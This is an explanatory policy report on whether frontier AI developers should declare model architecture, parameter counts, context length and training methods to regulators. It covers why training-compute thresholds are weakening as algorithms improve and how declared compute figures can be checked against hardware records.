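# Whether AI model architecture and algorithmic methods should be declared to regulators

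## What would developers declare, and to whom?

In a declaration of architecture and methods, a developer formally tells an authority, in confidence, how it built and trained an AI model. Governments mostly decide which of the most capable ("frontier") models to watch by the amount of computation used to train them. This measure has become a weaker guide because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. This raises the question of whether developers should also declare a model's size, design, the length of text it can handle, its training techniques, and perhaps its training code.

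### How developers build and train a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are the model's parameters, also called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these values. It runs text through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most leading models use a general design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention weighs how much each part of the text matters for interpreting the rest. "Architecture" covers this design and the specific choices within it, such as the number of layers and the form of attention.

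Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Rewards can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, and points out that the pretraining loss does not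 depend on this stage.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This takes few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used it to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread frontier abilities quickly.

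Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because of a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel subnetworks, the experts, in each layer, and a small component called the router scores them afresh for each token. Only the few with the highest scores do any work. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the output for a token with internal representation h is

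y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k highest-scoring experts,

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) the weight it gets from the router. Such a model therefore has two parameter counts. The total covers everything, and the active count covers only what a single token uses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model with 30 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters. The arithmetic per token follows the smaller number, while memory follows the larger, because every expert has to stay loaded.

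A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for its V4-Pro model, and reports pretraining it on more than 32 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A dense model with the same total, trained on the same text, would have needed roughly 33 times as much. If a developer declared a "number of parameters" without saying whether it was total or active, an official's compute estimate could be wrong by that factor.

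Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. V4-Pro's is one million tokens. The arithmetic for each new token and the memory for earlier text both grow with the length of the text, so much design work goes into limiting both. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as the earlier V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

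### Four levels of detail

A duty to "declare the architecture" could require anything from one line on a form to an entire code base. The table shows what four levels of declaration would contain for an invented model called Larch.

| Level | What the declaration of Larch would contain |
|---|---|
| Headline numbers | 800 billion total parameters, 40 billion active; context length of 500,000 tokens |
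| Named techniques | Transformer with mixture of experts, 256 experts per layer and 8 active per token; sparse attention; pretraining on 30 trillion tokens; reinforcement learning on mathematics and code; distillation from the developer's own larger model |
| Design choices with reasons | Why 256 experts and not 64: in trial runs the finer division reached the same pretraining loss with two thirds of the compute. How the developer stops the router from sending most tokens to a handful of experts. Which order of training tasks worked best, and which alternatives failed |
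| Training code | The programs that define the network, feed in the data, calculate rewards and update the parameters, with every setting |

An official could not recalculate Larch's training compute from the headline numbers alone, because that also requires the number of training tokens. With the token count, the rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining.

DeepSeek's public documentation for V4 identifies several techniques by name, including the mixture-of-experts framework, two forms of compressed attention, and the Muon optimiser, a procedure for adjusting parameters during training. It also outlines the later training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged their skills into a single model by distillation. Such names are informative when the techniques are already in the research literature. A method that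 a developer invented and never published has no name that an outsider would recognise, and an official would learn almost nothing from "proprietary attention mechanism".

A declaration that includes design choices and the reasons for them starts to contain information worth stealing. Larch's finer division of experts has a compute multiplier of 1.5, meaning it cuts the compute needed for the same result to two thirds. As long as nobody else knows this, it is an algorithmic secret, which is an unpublished method or design choice that gives its holder a compute multiplier or a new capability. The failed alternatives are also valuable, because a rival who reads about them can avoid repeating them. European law already has wording close to this level of detail. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the architecture and number of parameters, the training techniques, and "the key design choices including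 the rationale and assumptions made". This wording does not specify how much text is needed, and the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to comply, suggests about twenty words for the architecture.

Training code is the most complete level of declaration and the hardest to falsify. An official with enough skill could check the developer's written account against it. Anyone who obtained a copy could also run it, if they had the data and the chips.

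### Declaring, publishing and allowing inspection

A regulator here is a national or EU authority with legal powers over AI developers. What a developer declares to it is meant to stay confidential. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, developers who have signed the code give information to the EU's AI Office only when the office requests it. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and the recipients must protect trade secrets. Developers also give some of the documentation to companies that build products on the model, under separate confidentiality terms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes public documents, such as the system cards that developers release with their models, from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York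 and the EU require.

Publication makes the information available to everyone, including competitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public-facing transparency makes accountability much more likely, because the media, civil society and academic researchers can use the information alongside governments. The report also lists the loss of trade secrets among the drawbacks.

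Leading developers used to publish more than they do now. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change at OpenAI. The company described GPT-3 in a large research paper, withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute from its technical report, and has documented later models across separate system cards, launch posts and web pages. DeepSeek's openness is an exception to this trend. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed. Regulators can no longer rely on published research for this information.

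Unlike a national regulator, an international verifying body checks whether states and developers keep to an agreement, on behalf of governments that may distrust one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which declarations would include model weights, training data and training code, and verifiers would check that the declarations are correct and complete. That would go well beyond Annex XI. But the proposal relies on technology that would let the declaring party demonstrate compliance without leaking the sensitive material, so declaring the code need not mean giving officials a copy to read.

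In an inspection, officials or outside experts go to the material instead of the developer sending it to them. Inspection can be voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. A declaration is the developer's own account and may contain mistakes or omissions, which inspectors can catch if they have the expertise and enough time on site. The two therefore tend to be used together, with inspectors testing the claims in the declaration.

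### Exempted runs under a moratorium

So far, training a model has been assumed lawful unless a rule forbids it. A moratorium on frontier training would reverse this assumption for the largest projects, either for a limited period or until certain conditions are met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal by Sanders and Casar now before the US Congress, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and processes for reviewing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

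Their draft would let a technical body authorise larger runs as an exception, under its oversight, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted run is one that goes ahead with this kind of special approval while a moratorium is in force. Larch is about seven times the limit, so it could go ahead only as an exempted run.

An authority would probably want far more from Larch's developer in that situation than ordinary product law does, in large part because of timing. Signatories of the EU code must have their documentation ready when they place a model on the market, and by then anyone with access can test it. A developer has to apply for an exempted run before training, when there is no model to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI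 will be able to do. Most of the evidence available at that stage is therefore the plan for the run, including its methods.

The burden of proof also differs. Under product law, a developer that meets its duties may sell the model. Under a moratorium, training is prohibited unless the applicant can justify an exception. Other states also have an interest in the decision, because their own developers have stopped. Suppose a developer gets permission to train a medical model and uses an undeclared method with a large compute multiplier. It could produce a general model much stronger than the approved compute would suggest, and this would not be apparent from headline numbers alone. For such a run, the developer is likely to be asked for the reasons behind the design, or for the code. The draft treaty would require all training code and data even for the smaller runs it permits.

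### The dispute

An authority that has to judge a model's likely capability, or compare two models with the same training compute, has good reason to know the methods used, because they help determine what a model can do. Methods are also what rivals most want to learn. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's pretraining loss alone "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a survey of what AI companies disclose, Google cites trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering as reasons for withholding facts about compute and architecture. In another response in the index, a founding member of the industry's Frontier Model Forum argues that even a FLOP figure could hint at the company's approach once competitors combine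 it with the parameter count and a description of the architecture. A confidential declaration partly meets these objections to publication, because competitors cannot simply look the information up. A leak or theft could still expose it, and the damage would grow with the detail in each file and the number of developers whose files the authority holds.

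## Why is training compute no longer a sufficient measure?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. When governments began setting such thresholds in 2023, tests for dangerous capabilities were rudimentary, but developers could easily count the operations in a training run. Such thresholds assume that more compute means a more capable model. This was roughly true of models from the same year that used similar methods, but it is a poor assumption when comparing models built several years apart, or models from a developer with strong unpublished methods and one without them.

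### Why regulators chose compute

The assumption came from scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the pretraining loss falls predictably as model size, the amount of data and compute grow. In a simple form:

L = k · T^(−α)

Here L is the pretraining loss, T is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line, and predict the loss of a much larger one. Lower loss usually went with better performance on other tasks, so people began using compute as a proxy for capability.

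Compute was also a practical measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that it was the most suitable metric then available. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, outsiders can check the figure, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end chips of this kind.

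Heim and Koessler called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter. Models it picked out would be subject to notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and decisions about safeguards would depend on those steps.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that even using compute as a filter relies on it too heavily. In Hooker's view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale as well as thresholds require. Hooker's evidence included newer small models that had outperformed much larger ones from only a short time before. Heim and Koessler could accept most of this and still defend a filter. The remaining disagreement is about how fast the relationship changes, because a filter that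 goes out of date within a year or two will miss the models it is meant to find.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can count better methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual approach to the way economists estimate technological progress. They take the growth in output, subtract what extra labour and capital can explain, and attribute the remainder to technology. The equivalent model for AI is

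C = A · T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers can observe C and T, so they calculate A as C divided by T. One consequence is that anything that raises capability without adding compute ends up in A, including better training data.

A company can do this calculation more exactly for its own models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a compute multiplier of about 3 for one year's work.

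Outsiders rarely have such curves and have to compare published models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly methods improved. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The paper also concluded that growth in compute contributed more to performance gains over the period than better methods did.

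*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure. Models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025. The paper's statistical method combines many benchmarks by placing each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. From this scale, the paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This is higher than the earlier figure, though the paper describes its results as broadly consistent with previous work. Barnett cites a much wider range of estimates in the literature, from 3 to 60 times a year.

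### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates vary partly because they use different measures of performance. Text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also respond to reinforcement learning and other later training. An estimate based on benchmarks can therefore include kinds of progress that one based on text prediction leaves out.

A larger complication is that many methods help big models more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts has a compute multiplier of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the scaling law, a method that lowers k shifts the whole line down and has the same multiplier at every size, while a method that raises α makes the line steeper, so its multiplier grows with compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scale-dependent progress as an increase in the exponent,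 α.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had raised training efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations in small-scale experiments, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared models across a range of sizes and found that most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as did the gain from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this correction as the repair of a single mistake, after which ordinary tuning of the transformer has been roughly optimal.

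Algorithmic progress therefore has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers at the frontier of compute saw gains by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models saw gains closer to the rate at which hardware improves. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Researchers could correctly find an enormous multiplier when comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM at a very large scale, and a modest one when comparing two good transformers at a small scale.

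*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows what an extreme version would look like:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A to 200 changes nothing, while doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. If this model were correct, limiting compute would also limit capability, because no method could raise capability above T². The conventional model, C = A · T, has no such ceiling, so better methods will eventually make any fixed compute threshold ineffective.

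The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Davidson thinks the effect on companies' own figures is small. The company in the example could remove it by testing its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the multiplier would be 2.5 instead of about 3. These numbers are made up to show how the correction works, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones. The point about small projects is perhaps more useful to a regulator. A sixfold yearly gain among frontier models does not mean that someone with a few hundred chips gets the same benefit.

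### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by m each year, then after n years it has fallen to

T₀ / mⁿ

where T₀ is the compute needed today. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. It includes 10²⁴ FLOP because that is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Falls below 10²⁵ FLOP after | Falls below 10²⁴ FLOP after |
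|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months | 13 months |

If methods become six times more efficient each year, a pretraining run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the invented model Larch's, would in two years match one that takes about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. With a threefold yearly gain, it would match a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These calculations assume that the rate stays constant and applies at every scale. The evidence on scale suggests that the smaller figures in the table are too pessimistic.

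According to Barnett, an authority faces two problems as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. First, dangerous models may become possible below the threshold on chips that the authority already monitors, so it would have to lower the threshold. Second, they may become possible on clusters that nobody monitors because they are too small. A lower threshold doesn't address these clusters unless officials also monitor smaller sites, which is more expensive and more intrusive. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and governance based on compute would probably be infeasible. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know a method after an authority confiscated their chips.

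If regulators lowered the threshold each year at the average rate of algorithmic progress, they could still underestimate a company whose methods are ahead of the field. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that a frontier company may keep its innovations from spreading to the rest of the industry. Suppose two developers each declare a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of a 10²⁶ threshold. One uses published methods, while the other has an algorithmic secret with a compute multiplier of 3, so the first developer would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second's run. An official who saw only the compute figures would treat the two runs as equal, and would need to know something about the methods to tell them apart before training.

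### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Until recently, this mainly concerned developers who trailed the frontier. The leaders were expected to stay above any threshold because they kept building larger models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic released information that undermines this expectation. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same on X and attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

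*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it placed no limit on the pace of its own research. The California and New York laws on frontier AI use that figure as a threshold to identify the most advanced developers, so a developer could be among them without ever crossing it.

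The disclosure covers only "most" of the models. Commenting on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov read the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. However, backslashN reports a clarification from McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the low figures do not result from leaving out that stage of training.

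Nesov's estimates show how hard it is to work out training compute from outside. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a low-precision number format, using the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Afterwards, Nesov halved the estimated number of chips and reduced the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Part of the difficulty is that chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, so the same hardware running for the same time can produce different FLOP counts. Even a rule that uses only compute depends on the developer to declare the figure and explain how it was counted.

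The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) recommends that US obligations apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

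Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP helps for about 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year, or 25 months if they improve threefold, by the arithmetic above. A lower threshold also covers more companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that classifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the complaint that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The worry is reasonable for a threshold on compute alone, since chips get cheaper and more companies can afford a run of any given size. The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework would keep most startups out, but they would also leave out a small company with an exceptionally efficient method, which a compute threshold is already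 likely to miss.

### Computation and knowledge that the count leaves out

Even a perfect count of training compute would omit some of what makes a model capable, such as the computation it uses when it answers. "Reasoning" models produce long stretches of intermediate text before their final answer, and they often do better when they can produce more of it. By a common approximation, each token takes about two operations per active parameter. Larch has 40 billion active parameters, so a short answer of 500 tokens would take about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. If Larch first produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 400 times as much. Larch's training compute is the same in both cases, but with the longer reasoning it might solve problems that it otherwise could not.

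A developer or user could therefore raise a model's effective capability after the authority has classified it. Barnett suggests that if running a model for longer can make it dangerous, governments may also need to monitor how people use chips after training. This would be harder than monitoring training, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. Monitoring would be easier if the dangerous uses need very large amounts of computation, since they might then be possible only at big sites that an authority already watches.

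Distillation causes a different problem, because much of the compute behind a student model was used to train its teacher. If the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 10²⁴, a count that starts with the student's own training is two hundred times smaller than the teacher's. Yet the student may have abilities that 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training would not have produced. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's answers barely changes the total. Adding all of the teacher's training compute would overstate it, since a student that learned one narrow skill would appear to be as large a project as the teacher.

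Outsiders sometimes collect a model's outputs without permission and train another model on them, which Anthropic calls a distillation attack. Anthropic wants developers to have channels for reporting such attacks to the government agency and to one another. A regulator with those reports might notice that a small declared run had benefited from a much larger model, which the run's compute figure would not show.

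Developers can also reuse a model directly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain by the usual rule of thumb, and anyone can download its weights. A company that added 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning would increase the total by about one per cent. It might report 10²³ FLOP or slightly more than 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on whether the rule counts only new computation. A cumulative count is safer, but it requires a reliable record of where the model came from. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Copies can be passed on several times before anyone trains them further, and the last developer may not know the full history.

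### What compute thresholds can still do

Compute is still relevant. Kaplan distinguished the compute used in a single training run from the compute a company needs for research, and called the latter "perhaps the most important resource" for that work. Developers use it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. A company may need thousands of trial runs to find the method that keeps its final run under 10²⁶ FLOP, and a threshold on individual runs does not cover those trials.

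Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to think that large amounts of compute will continue to matter. If a method's advantage appears only at large scale, researchers without large clusters may never discover it. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress if most gains depend on scale. This would especially help a moratorium, because a limit on large runs would also slow the research that makes the limit less effective. Anthropic's results are some evidence against relying on this too heavily, since the company found ways to advance the frontier with runs of moderate size. But it did so with the resources of one of the world's largest AI developers, so its results are weak evidence of what a small secret project could achieve.

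An authority could look at a developer's total compute or spending as well as its largest run. Anthropic's proposed $1 billion research test is a rough version of this. The company also publishes how it allocates compute as one of three measurements of the pace of AI development, along with the share of research done by AI and the oversight of AI agents. A total is harder to reduce through clever methods than the figure for one run, but it would do little to identify a developer that buys few chips and mainly distils or modifies other companies' models.

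Compute is also still easier for governments to inspect than training methods, because it is physical. Barnett observes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors can visit these and count the machines, whereas a training method can exist in a few pages of notes or in one person's memory. However, Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread one training run across many clusters, each too small to require monitoring.

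People who study international agreements disagree about how much time this leaves. backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public because authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the newest methods have a compute multiplier of about 3, a rival with those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which is a hundred times the draft treaty's limit and ten times the threshold Anthropic proposed.

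A compute threshold can still work as a filter if it is low enough and an authority revises it often. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the harmless model's developer has to do some paperwork and an evaluation, while the dangerous model may get no official attention. Falling compute requirements are therefore a good reason to set the threshold low and accept that it will catch more harmless models. The threshold cannot rank the models it catches or show that one just below it is safe. Capability tests are better for both purposes, but an authority that stopped using compute would need another trigger that works before training starts.

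## What would each declared fact tell a regulator?

Some declared facts let an official check the compute figure, while others suggest which tests the model needs. A developer can make several of them misleading without stating anything false.

### Parameter count and mixture of experts

The parameter count is most useful for calculating training compute. The rule of thumb is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derives the six by counting the operations for a single token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six.

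DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, shows why the distinction between active and total parameters matters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. In most of the model's layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert.

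With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The correct figure is a third of that threshold, while the mistaken one is six times it. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) give the formula with the total number of parameters. They limit the formula to dense models, where total and active parameters are the same, but a hurried reader could miss that.

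A parameter count is a poor guide even to training compute unless the regulator also knows the number of training tokens. One model in the Commission's guidelines has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model needed about 1.7 times as much compute as the larger one.

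Parameter counts are also a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has 11 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower in DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models. Llama scored 49.0 to V3's 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 52.8 to V3's 64.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ranking models by total parameters gives the right order for these two but the wrong order for another pair in the same tests. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion total parameters and scored 43.4 on MATH, while the dense Qwen2.5 has 72 billion and scored 54.4.

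An official can tell from the total parameter count how much memory a model needs, and therefore who could run a leaked copy. A mixture-of-experts model is easier to run than its total count suggests. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics chip, can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second.

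Even the active parameter count can be misleading if a model uses the same parameters more than once. Suppose a model has 20 billion active parameters but passes each token through the same layers four times. The rule of thumb would understate its training compute by a factor of about four, even though the declared parameter count is accurate. Erben and colleagues point out that some image models also reuse parameters. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking for the number of operations per training token, which a developer already needs to plan a training run.

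### Checking a declared compute total

Once an official can calculate compute from the design, they can compare the result with an estimate from the hardware. The Commission's guidelines give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the developer achieved. The Commission lets developers use either method, but Erben and colleagues want regulators to compare both.

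DeepSeek published enough to do this for V3. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip performed 385 trillion operations per second, about 39% of its peak, and that each training token took about 250 billion operations.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
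| Total parameters, by mistake | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reported operations per token | 250 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips at reported speed | 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 385 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips at full peak speed | 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The mistaken figure of 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations is more than the chips could have performed, even at full speed for the whole run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which doubles their peak speed, but even at that speed the maximum is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

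The exact match between the two estimates of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is limited evidence for either, because DeepSeek's speed per chip appears to come from its own count of operations per token: 272.8 billion tokens a day at 250 billion operations each, across 2,048 chips, is 385 trillion operations per second per chip. If the count per token were wrong, both estimates would be wrong by the same proportion. An official could instead estimate the speed from the usual range of utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60%. That gives a wide range of 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of it below the EU threshold.

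The check works less well near a threshold. Suppose a developer used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but halved the token count in its declaration, giving a total of 8 × 10²⁴. If the true utilisation was 45%, the declared figures would imply 22.5%, which is low but believable. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of up to two, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an honest declaration of 8 × 10²⁴ could describe a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵.

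A more basic weakness is that the developer supplies all the inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical way to verify it. Cloud companies could provide an outside figure, because their billing records already include the number and type of chips used, how long they ran and how much power they drew. However, these records do not cover a developer's own data centres, and if a customer splits a run between providers, each provider's records show only part of it. Electricity use is another possible check, but Ansari found no published error rates for recognising AI training from power consumption.

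Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, partly because it keeps training methods private. This is a fair argument against demanding an architecture just to obtain a FLOP figure. But the hardware method cannot show how much compute each technique used when several share the same chips. It also misses computation on machines the developer cannot access, such as those running a rival's model that the developer queries over the internet. If the developer also declares the design, an official can calculate the compute a second way and check it against the hardware figure.

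### Context length

Context length affects training compute through attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a term for this to the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6ND + 3 × layers × attention dimension × sequence length × D

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the attention dimension is the size of the attention mechanism's output in each layer. The sequence length is the number of tokens the model handles at once during training.

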